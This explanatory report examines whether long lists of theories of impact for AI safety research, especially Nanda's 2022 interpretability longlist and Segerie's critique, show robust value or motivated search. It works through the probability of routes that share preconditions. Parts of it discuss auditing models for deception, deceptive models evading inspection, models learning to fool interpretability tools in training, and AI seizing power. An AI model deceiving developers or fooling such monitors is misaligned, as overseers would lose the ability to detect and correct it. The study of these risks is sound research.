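# Long lists of theories of impact in AI safety research: robust case or motivated search

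## What a list of theories of impact is and why its length is disputed

In AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, a *theory of impact* is an account of the steps by which a piece of research would make AI safer. Researchers use theories of impact to choose what to work on and to explain to colleagues and funders why the work deserves time and money. Some research agendas have only one, while others have a long list, and readers disagree about how to interpret a long list.

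Suppose a researcher lists twenty ways her work could reduce the risk from advanced AI. One reader finds the number reassuring, because even if half of them come to nothing, ten remain. Another reader suspects that she settled on the conclusion first and then looked for support, since someone with one very good reason would probably have given it and stopped.

The best-known example is Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), and other researchers have since compiled lists for AI auditing and the science of deep learning. In this report, a *longlist* is any list whose compiler collected many theories of impact for one agenda without first removing weak or overlapping ones.

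### Theories of impact, routes and interpretability

The phrase "theory of impact" is closely related to "theory of change", a term from the evaluation of social programmes. Koleros, Adrien and Tyrrell (2024) note in *Theories of Change in Reality* that evaluators often credit the first use of that term to Carol Weiss, in a 1995 Aspen Institute publication. According to the short history *TOC Origins*, Weiss complained that people involved in complex community programmes seldom had a clear idea of the "mini-steps" between their activities and their long-term goal. "Theory of impact" had appeared in the AI field by 2020, when Allan Dafoe published his essay *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*.

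A *route* is an item on a list of theories of impact, meaning one distinct way the research could help. Most of the examples here come from *interpretability*, research that tries to explain an AI model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. An interpretability researcher looks at the numerical activity inside a model while it answers a question and tries to work out which parts of that activity produced the answer and how, whereas a tester who grades the model's answers is studying it from outside.

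One theory of impact for interpretability is auditing. Before releasing a trained model, a developer looks inside it for signs of unintended goals and holds it back if it finds any. Another is norm setting. If inspecting models becomes easy enough, people may come to expect it of any company that wants to release one. A third is regulation, since governments could write better rules if they had tools to check compliance.

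Each of these routes is a *conjunctive case*, one that succeeds only if all of its parts hold. For auditing to help, the tools must be able to detect the bad goals, and the developer must run them on the right model and act on an unwelcome result. A list of routes is a *disjunctive case*, one that succeeds if at least one of its parts holds. Regulation could still do some good even if auditing failed completely. A longlist is therefore usually a disjunction of conjunctions, and a one-line item may depend on four or five conditions, which are the mini-steps that Weiss wanted people to write down.

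*Impact stories for model internals* (2023), which grew out of a workshop session for AI researchers, suggests some questions for identifying a route's conditions: how much a human has to understand, how much of the model the analysis must cover and how rigorously, and whether looking inside the model is essential or some other method would do. The answers can differ a lot within what looks like a single route. Auditing, for example, includes both finding dangerous capabilities and showing that a model has none. A crude method can be enough to find one, but showing that there are none is far harder because the auditor has to be extremely thorough.

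### The robustness reading

Some readers find a long list reassuring because they think its routes to impact would fail for different reasons, so the overall case would survive the loss of any one. Nanda took roughly this view when he looked back on his list and wrote that it is better to have "a bunch in mind" than to reason backwards from one fragile theory of change.

Testing the claim requires a measure of "the total", usually *expected value*, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. A route with a 1 per cent chance of producing a benefit of 100 units has an expected value of 1 unit. If a list has twenty such routes and their benefits simply add up, its expected value is 20, and removing any one route leaves 19. A second list might also have twenty routes, but with an 18.1 per cent chance of producing the 100 units on one route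 and a 0.1 per cent chance on each of the other nineteen. Its expected value is also 20 (18.1 plus 1.9), but if the main route fails, only 1.9 is left. Only the first list is robust, so counting the items on a list is not enough to show whether it is robust.

The expected value doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose all twenty of the 1 per cent routes can work only if researchers first learn to read a model's goals from its internals. This is a *shared precondition*, something that must be true for any of several routes to work, so that they all fail together if it is false. The sum is still 20, because expected values add whether or not the routes depend on one another. But discovering that nobody can read goals in this way would now remove the whole 20 at once. A later section gives some simple formulas for how this kind of dependence changes the chance that at least one route works.

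Someone can therefore test the robustness reading by listing what each route needs to work. If the reading is right, these requirements will mostly differ, and learning that one route has failed should leave the estimates for the others roughly unchanged.

Whether interpretability fails independently of other safety approaches is a separate question from whether the routes within interpretability fail independently of one another, though the two are easy to confuse. *Impact stories for model internals* mentions, as a possible advantage of looking inside models, that such methods differ from other approaches to safety and so "might fail in uncorrelated ways". That is a reason for a funder to support interpretability alongside, say, behavioural testing, but the routes within interpretability could all fail together while behavioural testing still worked.

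### The motivated-search reading

The suspicious reader claims that the list came from *motivated search*, which means looking for reasons to support a conclusion one already wants and stopping when there are enough. If so, the list would have been about as long even if the agenda were worthless.

*The Bottom Line* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives a well-known parable for this. One of two sealed boxes contains a diamond, and a clever arguer offers to argue that it is in whichever box the higher bidder owns. The arguer writes down the conclusion first and then picks the signs that favour it. The conclusion therefore depends on who paid, and would have been the same wherever the diamond was.

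The *likelihood ratio* makes this precise. It is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. In *The Bottom Line*, boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have a blue stamp. If 60 per cent of boxes with diamonds have the stamp and 20 per cent of empty boxes do, the likelihood ratio is 3. Someone who gave a box even odds of holding a diamond should move to odds of 3 to 1, or 75 per cent, after seeing the stamp. If the stamp were equally common on both kinds of box, the ratio would be 1 and seeing the stamp should not change the odds.

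The evidence from a long list is that the researcher came up with, say, twenty routes to impact. Suppose that researchers with valuable agendas manage this 90 per cent of the time. If those with worthless agendas manage it 80 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.125, and a reader who began at even odds should move only to about 53 per cent. If they manage it 10 per cent of the time, the ratio is 9 and the reader should move to 90 per cent. The percentages are made up, but they show that the disagreement is about how easily a person can find twenty routes for an agenda that has no value. The suspicious reader thinks 80 per cent is closer to the truth than 10 per cent.

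There is some reason to think that producing a long list takes some effort. Kunda (1990), in *The case for motivated reasoning*, concluded that people are more likely to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can construct justifications that seem reasonable. On that account, people should run out of plausible routes to impact sooner for a hopeless agenda than for a good one. It is hard to say how much sooner, because each route only has to sound possible, which is a low bar for research on a technology as general as AI.

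A direct test would be to ask people to list routes to impact for agendas they think little of, and see whether those lists are much shorter. Without that test, a reader can look for signs of how the list was compiled, such as routes that were considered and rejected, or ways the work could do harm. *Impact stories for model internals* notes one such harm under the route of communicating the risks of AI, where progress in interpretability could also create a false sense of security.

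Some suspicious readers go further and treat a long list as evidence *against* the agenda, which requires a likelihood ratio below 1. They would be right if researchers with one excellent route to impact tended to publish that route alone, while those without one padded their lists. Perhaps researchers do this, but the claim needs separate evidence, because it doesn't follow from the fact that anyone can write a long list.

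### How readers respond to many reasons

Experiments on persuasion suggest that both reactions are common and can occur in the same person. In Garcia-Marques and Loureiro's *Perceived Diagnosticity and Persuasibility Bias of Persuasive Features*, participants treated the number of arguments for a claim as a sign of its validity. In *15 reasons you should read this article!*, the marketing researcher Rhia Catapano (2023) describes three experiments she ran with Mohamed Hussein and Zakary Tormala in which a larger number also had a drawback. In one, 369 people saw a social media post that gave either three or nine reasons to try a brand of iced coffee. Those who saw nine rated the person posting as more expert but also more biased. Their attitude to the coffee was slightly more favourable, but they were no more interested in trying it. In another, 374 people read either one or ten positive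 reviews of a restaurant by the same reviewer. Those who read ten rated the reviewer as more expert and more biased, but their attitude to the restaurant was no different.

The third experiment, with 969 people and between one and ten reviews, tested how many reviews it takes to make readers suspicious. Perceived bias was already higher with two reviews than with one. Most participants (84 per cent) expected a reviewer to leave only one, and Catapano's explanation is that readers become wary when a source exceeds the norm for the setting. The norm for a research agenda is much less clear.

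Readers' view of the source's motive also seems to matter. In an advertising study summarised by Priceonomics, readers treated additional claims from an objective source as additional evidence, but when the source was trying to persuade them, claims beyond the third did not help. *When the "Charm of Three" Fades* (2022) replicated the peak at three only among consumers who did not engage in mental imagery. The finding still fits the dispute over longlists fairly well, because a reader who thinks the compiler is reporting what colleagues believe will weigh the items differently from one who thinks the compiler is trying to persuade.

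These are studies of coffee, restaurants and advertisements, and they measure how people react. Whether the reaction is justified depends on the list.

### Routes and arguments

Part of the disagreement comes from confusion about whether the items are routes to impact or arguments for a claim. Routes are events, any of which would produce value. If an audit catches a dangerous model, for example, that does some good whatever happens with regulation. Arguments are pieces of evidence for a single claim, such as that today's AI models sometimes deceive their developers. An experiment, a theoretical consideration and an expert's opinion could each change how likely that claim is, but none of them would make it true.

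Routes and arguments therefore combine by different rules. The expected values of routes add up, with a deduction where two routes would prevent the same harm. A weak route adds a little and takes nothing away from the others unless it could backfire. Arguments combine through their likelihood ratios, which multiply if the arguments are independent. An argument that restates an earlier one adds nothing, and an argument with a ratio below 1 lowers confidence in the claim the others support.

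A theory of impact is easy to confuse with an argument for the research because the same sentence can serve as both. *The paradox of argument strength* (Obermaier and Koch, 2024) describes a very common type of argument, the argument from consequences, which supports a course of action by citing its good consequences. "Regulators could use these tools to check models" describes a route to impact, and it is also an argument from consequences when offered as a reason to fund the research. Nanda's post has "theories of impact" in its title but calls its items "arguments" in the text. In one of them, Nanda asks in what world understanding these systems would not be helpful, without describing a route.

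The reassured reader treats the list as a set of routes to impact and asks what would be left if some of them failed. The suspicious reader treats it as evidence that the agenda is worth pursuing and asks whether the list would look any different if the agenda weren't. These questions can have different answers, because someone determined to defend an agenda may happen to have picked a good one. Suppose an enthusiast was determined to list twenty theories and got there with four sound routes, each with its own preconditions, and sixteen items of padding. The length of her list is almost no evidence for the agenda, since she would have reached twenty in any case, but the agenda is still robust because of the four sound routes.

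Conversely, someone with no stake in the agenda might collect one route to impact from each of twenty colleagues and end up with twenty routes that all require a reliable way to detect deception inside a model.

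## The 2022 list for interpretability and the argument over it

Neel Nanda published *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* on 11 March 2022, while working at the AI company Anthropic. He kept hearing different accounts of how interpretability would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, and he wanted to think about them more clearly because he did this research himself. He began by listing the ones he had heard, which took one to three hours. Several came from a post by Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, about the views of the interpretability researcher Chris Olah.

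The list therefore mostly records what people in the field were telling one another, so it is a poor example of one person searching for reasons. However, most of the people Nanda heard from presumably liked interpretability already.

Nanda announced 19 routes. The page now has 20, the last of which he credits to Tao Lin. He warned that he had not thought hard about the categories, that some of the routes overlapped substantially, and that with effort he could cut the number a lot. He could also have reached 22 by separately numbering the two routes he listed as sub-points of the sixth.

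### The routes on the list

Nanda did not group the routes, but they fall roughly into five kinds.

Three of the theories are forms of auditing. In the first, a developer checks a finished model for *misalignment*, meaning goals or behaviour that the developer did not intend, and releases the model only if it passes. In the second, the developer checks only for deception. Nanda thought this would be much easier, and that researchers might manage it just by looking at random parts of a model and working out what they do. He offered it as a fallback in case interpretability turned out harder than he hoped. In the third, the developer checks early in training and stops any run that looks bad. A run stopped early costs less, so the developer can make many more attempts at a safe model on the same budget.

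Five routes would use interpretability to change the training itself. Human raters can now reward a model only for doing the right thing, but with interpretability they could reward it for doing so for the right reasons. In schemes where people use each AI system to help train a more capable one, they could check the system at every step. Nanda noted that these two routes overlap a lot. Developers could also watch for misalignment during training and intervene before the model can hide it. Or they could put an interpretability tool into the *loss function*, the score that training minimises, so that bad reasoning is penalised directly. The model might then learn to satisfy the tool without reasoning any better. Nanda's ambitious version needs a tool that the model can't fool, while his modest version needs only one that is hard to fool. Lin's addition is a variant of this for *eliciting latent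 knowledge*, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. It would penalise models whose behaviour needs a long explanation, on the theory that the explanation is longer when a model is simulating what a human would believe.

Four routes concern scientific understanding. If researchers can see why a model gave a bad answer, other safety work should go faster. They might find laws that predict how future models will behave, or learn to foresee sudden jumps in ability. They could also look for real examples of dangers known only from theory, such as a model that seems safe while it deceives its developers. Such an example could persuade sceptics to work on the problem or, if the problem proved very hard, help the field agree to slow down.

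Another five theories work by changing what other people do. Besides norm setting and regulation, Nanda suggests that rival developers could inspect one another's systems and so trust one another more. The other two are shifts in the culture of machine learning. The field could come to understand models better and so learn how they fail, and it could notice how little it understands. Nanda illustrates the second shift with Olah's analogy of a bridge. Someone who has only seen people pile up wood to make a bridge may not see what could go wrong with a bigger one, but after watching an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, she will notice when nobody has done the analysis.

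Three items remain. *Microscope AI* means training a system on a complex task, studying how it does the task, and then doing the task ourselves without ever deploying the system. People could also train trustworthy AI systems to interpret more powerful ones. The third item, "Epistemic learned helplessness", is the one mentioned earlier that describes no route to impact. In it, Nanda asks whether interpretability needs a theory of impact at all.

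The items are so short that people can disagree about what is on the list. One reader admired the list but was surprised not to find extracting scientific knowledge from models on it. Nanda answered that he would class this under microscope AI, an item the reader had not recognised as the same idea.

### The ratings

Nanda also ran a small discussion group whose members scored each of the original 19 items out of ten. Sorted into the five kinds above, the results look like this:

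| Kind of route | Items, with their place in the rated order |
|---|---|
| Auditing | Auditing for deception (2), auditing a finished model (3), auditing a training run (10) |
| Use during training | Checking each step when AI systems help train others (5), intervening on training (6), improving human feedback (8), tools in the loss function (13), eliciting latent knowledge (not rated) |
| Scientific understanding | Speeding up other safety research (1), evidence about theorised dangers (4), predicting future systems (7), forecasting sudden jumps (11) |
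| Norms, regulation and culture | Norm setting (12), learning how models fail (14), noticing how little the field understands (16), regulation (18), trust between developers (19) |
| The rest | AIs that interpret other AIs (9), no theory of impact needed (15), microscope AI (17) |

All five routes that depend on norms, regulation or culture ranked in the bottom eight, and the group even ranked the item with no theory of impact above regulation. But Nanda called the scores "very off-the-cuff hot takes" and told readers not to take them seriously or expect the participants to stand by them. A ranking also can't show whether the value is spread evenly across the routes or comes mostly from one.

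Among the highly rated routes, the group disagreed most about auditing a finished model. Nanda was keen on it because a model gets no feedback on how its internal activity looks to an observer, so even an expert deceiver would have had no practice at disguising it. Nanda doubted that anyone could use interpretability tools in training, because training would push the model towards whatever fooled them. Others disagreed on both points. They replied that disguising internal activity might be easy, for instance if the model acted from habit and had no deceptive thought at the crucial moment. They also thought a tool used in training could steer the model away from deception, since the model would have to be a clumsy deceiver before it became a skilled one, and the tool could catch it at that stage.

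If Nanda is right, a developer who trains a model against an interpretability tool may ruin the tool for a later audit. The list would then contain routes that one developer cannot fully use together, so adding up their separate values would overstate their combined value.

In a later review of the post, Nanda wrote that some of the theories were much more important than others, but that his main point that interpretability could help in many ways basically stood. He went back and forth on whether researchers should think about theories of impact from day to day or simply do good science and pursue useful results within reach. Either way, he preferred having several routes to impact in mind to relying on a single fragile one. This is good advice for a researcher deciding what to do next, even if the list is a weak argument for funding her. She can switch to another route when one fails, as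 long as the two don't depend on the same thing.

### Segerie's objections to the routes

In August 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who had taught interpretability, published a long reply called *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He said he had deliberately overstated his claims to give readers specific points to dispute. His general objections were that other methods usually work better, that the interpretability agenda pursues too many aims at once, and that it could do harm. He also answered Nanda's routes to impact individually, giving two of them separate sections.

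One theory was that interpretability could help predict what future systems will do. Nanda's example was the *induction head*, a component of language models that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word in a text and copies what followed it. Induction heads form abruptly during training, which shows that models can gain abilities suddenly. Segerie replied that researchers had learned this from the model's behaviour, by regularly measuring its performance and testing when it became able to copy a random sequence. Interpretability added only that induction heads appeared at the same time. He said the same of *grokking*, where a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly learns the general rule. Researchers observed it first and then looked inside the network for an explanation. Segerie asked for counterexamples and suggested reading the latest conference papers to find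 out what future systems will do.

This objection is fair to raise against Nanda's example, but it is weaker against the broader route to impact. Nanda claimed that interpretability *may* one day allow such predictions, and its failure to produce any by 2023 makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The other was auditing for deception, which Segerie considered the main motivation for the field. He could not see how looking at random parts of a model would help. Researchers had worked out in detail how GPT-2, a small language model, chooses between two names when it completes a sentence, but they learned nothing about deception from it. He also cited Hubinger's ranking of eight levels of interpretability, in which only the top two offered any means of dealing with deception. Segerie put the field at level two, with negative results already at level four. He thought that if a company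 announced it had caught a model deceiving people, it would most likely have done so by ordinary prompting.

He also took his deepest objection from Hubinger, which is that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when an auditor inspects it. A factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for seizing it, but could still do so when a chance came. Better tools would not solve this, because there would be nothing yet for them to find.

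Segerie's appendix, where he answers the whole list, is more useful than either section for judging the list's length. Six of his twenty answers refer back to his answer to another route. He makes mostly the same objections to intervening on training and auditing a training run as he does to auditing for deception, so if those objections are right, at least three routes fail together. He also repeats most of his objections to predicting future systems against forecasting sudden jumps, and most of his objections to norm setting against regulation. A defender could dispute the objections and still accept that the same ones apply to several routes, which fits Nanda's own warning about overlap.

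Another of Segerie's answers is that interpretability is "not the most direct way" to the goal. He says this six times, about routes as different as norm setting and improving human feedback. The route itself may work, but Segerie objects that interpretability would add little to the *baseline*, meaning what people would achieve on that route without it, by simpler methods or through other people's efforts. For example, developers can already test a model's behaviour before release, and he thought norms should develop around those tests. This objection has to be checked for each route, since testing behaviour may be a good substitute for interpretability on some routes but not others.

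He also accepted the group's favourite route, speeding up other safety research, but only if other routes succeed, and he thought almost all of them would fail. If that condition holds, the top item on the list is not an independent route to impact. But he gives no argument for the condition, and it doesn't seem to hold in general. Knowing why a model gave a bad answer could help someone design better training even if no audit ever worked.

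### The argument over method

In a comment on Segerie's post, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo called this way of judging research the wrong type of reasoning for novel science. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo thought interpretability was the best bet for a principled understanding of how neural networks work, and that this was reason enough to do it. He also thought safety researchers spend too much time planning backwards from the outcome they want and too little looking for questions on which they can get quick feedback from the real world. But he agreed with Segerie that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability.

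Segerie answered that this defence "proves too much", since it would cover any research, and that the only way to assess an agenda was to go through its particular difficulties. Ngo then said that researchers should look for deep problems with fascinating phenomena, especially where they can get rapid feedback from reality, and that any stricter test would have ruled out almost all the great science of the past.

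Ngo's test does exclude some research, so Segerie's charge isn't quite right. But the test selects for promising science, and plenty of promising science, such as astronomy, has no bearing on AI safety. Ngo still needs a theory of impact, even a vague one, to explain how understanding neural networks better would lead to safer ones.

Ngo's argument also undermines the list. If nobody can foresee the main uses of a breakthrough, they won't be on anybody's list, and twenty foreseeable routes are weak evidence about the agenda's value. Someone who agrees with Ngo should therefore give little weight to the length of Nanda's list or to whether Segerie refutes most of its items. Nanda wrote that he largely agreed with Ngo's response.

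Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, took a position between the two. He described interpretability as a bet on new "affordances", meaning new abilities that researchers can use to build safety techniques. One example was a tool that checks claims about which topics a model is considering when it answers a question. In *debate*, a technique where AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, the debaters could use such a tool to criticise each other's hidden reasoning as well as their stated arguments. Another tool might identify which considerations determine a model's answer. Testers could use it to construct situations that make the model go wrong, and investigators could use it after an accident to find out whether the model had deceived anyone or lacked a relevant fact.

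Shah preferred projects that extended what interpretability could do. He didn't plan backwards from these examples, because he thought it very hard to predict which tools would emerge. He also liked to try methods on practical tasks, because researchers who have misunderstood a model will fail at them.

His account suggests counting tools instead of uses. A single tool can serve several routes, as in the second example, and those routes then all depend on it. Nanda's list is organised by use, so readers have to work out how many tools it requires.

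Shah also pointed out that some of Segerie's objections apply to almost any technique for building safe models, including his arguments that interpretability could help people build more powerful AI and that training against a tool teaches a model to trick it. Segerie largely conceded this and explained that he thought most technical work was less important than governance. That disagreement is about priorities between fields and doesn't depend on the number of routes on Nanda's list.

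Another commenter accused Ngo, and people who argued like him, of a *motte and bailey*, which means making a bold claim, retreating to a modest one when challenged, and then carrying on as if the bold one had been defended. The modest claim was that it would be great to understand neural networks better, and the bold one was that current interpretability research would soon produce an understanding useful for safety. Someone else made a similar point with superconductors. Explaining how they work is difficult and may not succeed, and designing one that is cheap to produce is a separate problem that can stay unsolved for decades afterwards. Ngo replied that Segerie's post had mixed sensible arguments with unjustified assertions. He objected in particular to arguments of the form "I don't see how", since nobody sees how to do something until someone invents a way. *EIS XIII* (2024), part of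 Stephen Casper's series on interpretability, repeated the motte-and-bailey charge, this time against the way Anthropic promoted its research.

A list of any length makes this kind of retreat easy if it mixes vague items with specific ones. Nanda's includes the claim that understanding must help somehow, which is almost impossible to deny, and the claim that an audit could reveal deception, which is very contestable. When a critic attacks the audit claim, a defender can fall back on the vague one and still cite twenty routes. Nanda didn't do this himself, but readers can guard against it by counting only the items that give steps.

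More than a year later, Segerie reviewed his post and noted how far he still believed each claim. He was glad to have written it but now thought parts of it were wrong. He remained more than 90 per cent confident that interpretability was not a good way to predict future systems. He now found it a little too strong to call detecting deception with interpretability "out of reach", though he still thought it much simpler to look for deception by other means. He thought he had probably been wrong that the research would do harm by making AI more powerful. He also moved towards his critics on method, saying he had been too dismissive of the indirect benefits of understanding models and had become more sympathetic to exploratory work that might lead to tools nobody could yet foresee.

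### Other lists

The page for *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* links to several later lists. A second list for interpretability appeared on 13 April 2022, a month after Nanda's. One for the science of deep learning, the study of how neural networks learn, followed on 1 December 2022, and one for AI auditing on 13 November 2023. Interpretability is a core part of the science of deep learning, and the list for that field repeats some of the interpretability routes. A funder who compared the two agendas by counting routes would therefore credit some of the same benefits to both. But the compiler of the deep learning list discussed reasons for scepticism and separated side benefits, such as the agenda's appeal to academics, from the main case, arguing that they were welcome but should not be the reason for choosing the work.

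Other posts on the uses of interpretability gave shorter lists. One from May 2022 offered seven scenarios, and one from September 2023 offered three ways interpretability could have an impact.

*Impact stories for model internals*, from the summer of 2023, describes a workshop exercise that was inspired by Nanda's list and had eleven entries. Its organiser had found that single items in the existing lists sometimes mixed several distinct ideas, or that a headline was important for reasons other than the ones given. The new list was about half as long as Nanda's but included routes that his did not spell out, such as editing a model's internals to change its behaviour. It also included *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which means checking whether a model produced an answer by its usual process or a different one, even if nobody understands either process. Norm setting and regulation had no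 entries of their own. Two people sorting the same field can therefore produce lists of quite different lengths, and the longer list is not necessarily more complete.

Before the workshop, three of the volunteers who gave feedback each named a different favourite route: understanding possible dangers, model editing and auditing. Attendees were most excited about auditing, removing unwanted knowledge from models, anomaly detection, eliciting latent knowledge and general scientific understanding. The organiser was surprised by how much their reasons for doing the same kind of research varied.

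## The chance that at least one route works

A list of unlikely routes can still make a strong case, since only one of them has to work. How strong it is depends on the chance of each route and on whether the routes tend to fail together. With twenty routes at 3 per cent each, the chance that at least one works is about 46 per cent if they are independent, but it could be 10 per cent if they tend to fail together.

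### Estimating one route

Nanda did not say how likely any of his routes was to work, but in a comment on his post Rohin Shah set out what auditing would need in order to work. He started from a dilemma. If an auditor finds a model safe, the model would have been just as safe without the audit. If the auditor finds that the model would cause a catastrophe, the developer holds it back, but a less careful developer using the same approach releases a similar model and causes the catastrophe anyway.

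Shah saw one way for an alarming audit to help. The developer could show everyone else the evidence, which might persuade them to slow down and give safety research time to catch up. He said this would work only if people had been uncertain about the danger beforehand, the tools produced evidence that convinced most of them, and the extra time changed the outcome. He was sceptical that the whole world would coordinate, especially as powerful AI became cheaper to build.

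Shah gave no probabilities, but some made-up ones show how the arithmetic works. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that people are still uncertain about the danger. If they are, there is a 30 per cent chance that the tools produce evidence that convinces most of them. If that happens too, there is a 20 per cent chance that the extra time makes the difference. The chance that all three conditions hold is the product:

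P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03

So this route has a 3 per cent chance of working. Each number has to assume that the earlier conditions hold. Evidence probably convinces undecided people more easily than people in general, so using the general figure for B would make the answer too low.

Shah preferred using interpretability tools during training, partly because that route has fewer conditions. The model must be one that would otherwise become deceptive, and the tools must remove the deception. He added that a route with fewer conditions isn't always more likely to work. Two conditions with a 10 per cent chance each give a combined chance of 1 per cent, lower than the 3 per cent for the three conditions above.

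A year later, in March 2023, Shah added a note saying he had undersold auditing. If rivals know that a developer audits its models thoroughly, they have less reason to fear that it will release something dangerous, and so less reason to race it. He had no strong opinion on how this would play out, but it seemed important to him. This effect also answers part of his dilemma, since an audit could reassure rivals even if it found nothing wrong. If the effect had, say, an independent 2 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe, auditing as a whole would have a chance of about 5 per cent.

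Another commenter suggested more ways audits could help. Every major developer might adopt the tools. A developer with a large lead might have time to fix a model that failed, or it could warn the others that a certain training method kept producing unsafe models. Shah agreed that these were plausible. Someone else replied to him that a developer can't treat training another model after a failed audit as an independent chance of success, because the next model will probably fail in the same way unless the developer understands what went wrong.

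The same problem arises between routes. If one of them fails, the reason may also apply to the next.

### Combining twenty routes

Suppose a list has twenty routes with a 3 per cent chance each, and suppose they are independent, meaning that whether one works makes no difference to whether the others do. The easiest way to find the chance that at least one works is to find the chance that they all fail and subtract it from 1. Each route fails with probability 0.97, so all twenty fail with probability 0.97 multiplied by itself twenty times, which is about 0.54. That leaves a 46 per cent chance that at least one works. In symbols, for *n* independent routes with chance *p* each:

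P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46

Adding the twenty chances would give 60 per cent instead. That is too high, because when several routes work, the sum counts that case once for each of them.

Now suppose that all twenty routes have a shared precondition, which has a 10 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, each route has a 30 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. Each route still has a 3 per cent chance overall (0.1 × 0.3), so someone who estimated them separately would write down the same twenty numbers as before. But 90 per cent of the time the precondition is false and every route fails. In the other 10 per cent, at least one route almost certainly works, since the chance of all twenty failing is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. If *c* is the chance of the precondition and *q* is the chance of each route once it is met:

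P(at least one works) = c × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ] = 0.1 × (1 − 0.7²⁰) ≈ 0.10

Engineers call this problem *common-mode failure*. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, whose reactor had five emergency systems for cooling its core. The designers had not separated the systems' electrical cables, and a single fire damaged all five systems. If each system had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, an engineer who assumed the failures were independent would have put the chance of losing all five at 1 in 10 billion.

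Real lists probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose the twenty routes form four groups of five, and each group has its own precondition with a 10 per cent chance, independent of the other three. The formula for a shared precondition gives the chance that at least one route in a given group works:

G = 0.1 × (1 − 0.7⁵) ≈ 0.083

The four groups are independent of one another, so they combine in the same way as independent routes:

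P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − G)⁴ ≈ 1 − 0.917⁴ ≈ 0.29

The table shows how the chance that at least one route works grows with the length of the list in each case. Every route has a 3 per cent chance of working.

| Number of routes | All independent | Groups of five, each with its own precondition | One precondition for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 5 | 14% | 8% | 8% |
| 10 | 26% | 16% | 10% |
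| 20 | 46% | 29% | 10% |

Going from five routes to twenty raises the chance that at least one works by about 31 percentage points if the routes are independent, but by only 1.7 points if they all share the precondition. In the shared case, no number of further routes could raise the total above 10 per cent. Someone with five such routes would gain more from one new route that doesn't need the precondition, which would add 2.8 points, than from fifteen more that do.

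A shared precondition lowers the total chance much less if it is likely to be met. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of being met and each route then has a 6 per cent chance of working, so that each route's overall chance is still 3 per cent. The chance that at least one of twenty routes works is then about 35 per cent, not far below the figure for independent routes. So a critic has to argue both that the routes share a precondition and that it is unlikely to be met.

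Without any information about how the routes are related, the twenty separate chances settle very little. The total must be at least as high as the chance of the likeliest route, and it can't exceed the sum of all the chances (or 100 per cent, if the sum is larger). These limits are the *Fréchet bounds*, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one works) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

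If each of the twenty routes has a 3 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is between 3 and 60 per cent. It is 3 per cent if the routes all succeed or fail together, and 60 per cent if no two of them can both succeed.

The chance that at least one route works can exceed 46 per cent only if the routes tend to work in different circumstances. Nanda's two fallbacks may meet this condition. He proposed auditing for deception in case interpretability was hard, and a coordinated slowdown in case making AI safe was hard. A list of such routes would be more robust than an equally long list of independent ones. But both fallbacks still need tools that can recognise deception.

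Dependence between routes doesn't change the expected value if every success is worth the same. With the shared precondition, an average of six routes work when it is met and none when it isn't, so the overall average is 0.6, the same as for independent routes. The chance of at least one success matters more when the routes would all prevent the same catastrophe, because a second success then adds little to the first.

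### Learning from the failure of a route

If the routes share the 10 per cent precondition, each failure is some evidence that the precondition is false, so it should lower the estimates for the other routes. After one failure, the chance that each remaining route works falls from 3 per cent to about 2.2 per cent. If the routes are independent, that chance stays at 3 per cent however many have failed.

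After five failures it falls much further. Five routes would all fail 17 per cent of the time if the precondition were true (0.7⁵) and 100 per cent of the time if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the new chance of the precondition:

(0.1 × 0.17) ÷ (0.1 × 0.17 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.018

Multiplying this by 0.3 gives each of the fifteen remaining routes a chance of about 0.5 per cent. They look as varied as before, but together they have less than a 2 per cent chance of producing anything.

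If one route works, the precondition must be true, and the chance that each of the others will work rises from 3 per cent to 30 per cent. A funder who suspects a shared precondition therefore has a reason to try the quickest and cheapest route early, even if it wouldn't do much good by itself.

### Shared preconditions among the interpretability routes

At least three plausible preconditions recur across the routes in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*. The explanations must be *faithful*, meaning that they describe what the model actually computes and don't just happen to fit its answers. The tools must work on the strongest models, which are the most likely to be dangerous, as well as on the small ones that are convenient to study. And the people who control a model, usually its developers, must act on what the tools find.

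Thirteen of Nanda's twenty items seem to need faithful explanations of very capable models: the three kinds of auditing, the five uses during training, norm setting, regulation, trust between developers, microscope AI, and the use of AI systems to interpret other AI systems. Six more could do some good with partial explanations or with work on smaller models: speeding up other safety research, predicting future systems, forecasting sudden jumps, finding evidence about theorised dangers, and the two shifts in the culture of machine learning. The remaining item describes no route.

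Suppose each of the nineteen routes has a 3 per cent chance of working overall, the thirteen share a precondition that has a 10 per cent chance of being met, and the other six are independent. The chance that at least one of the thirteen works is then just under 10 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for the six, although the six are fewer than half as many. The chance that at least one of all nineteen works is about 25 per cent. If the precondition had a 50 per cent chance instead, and each route still had a 3 per cent chance overall, the chance for all nineteen would be about 40 per cent.

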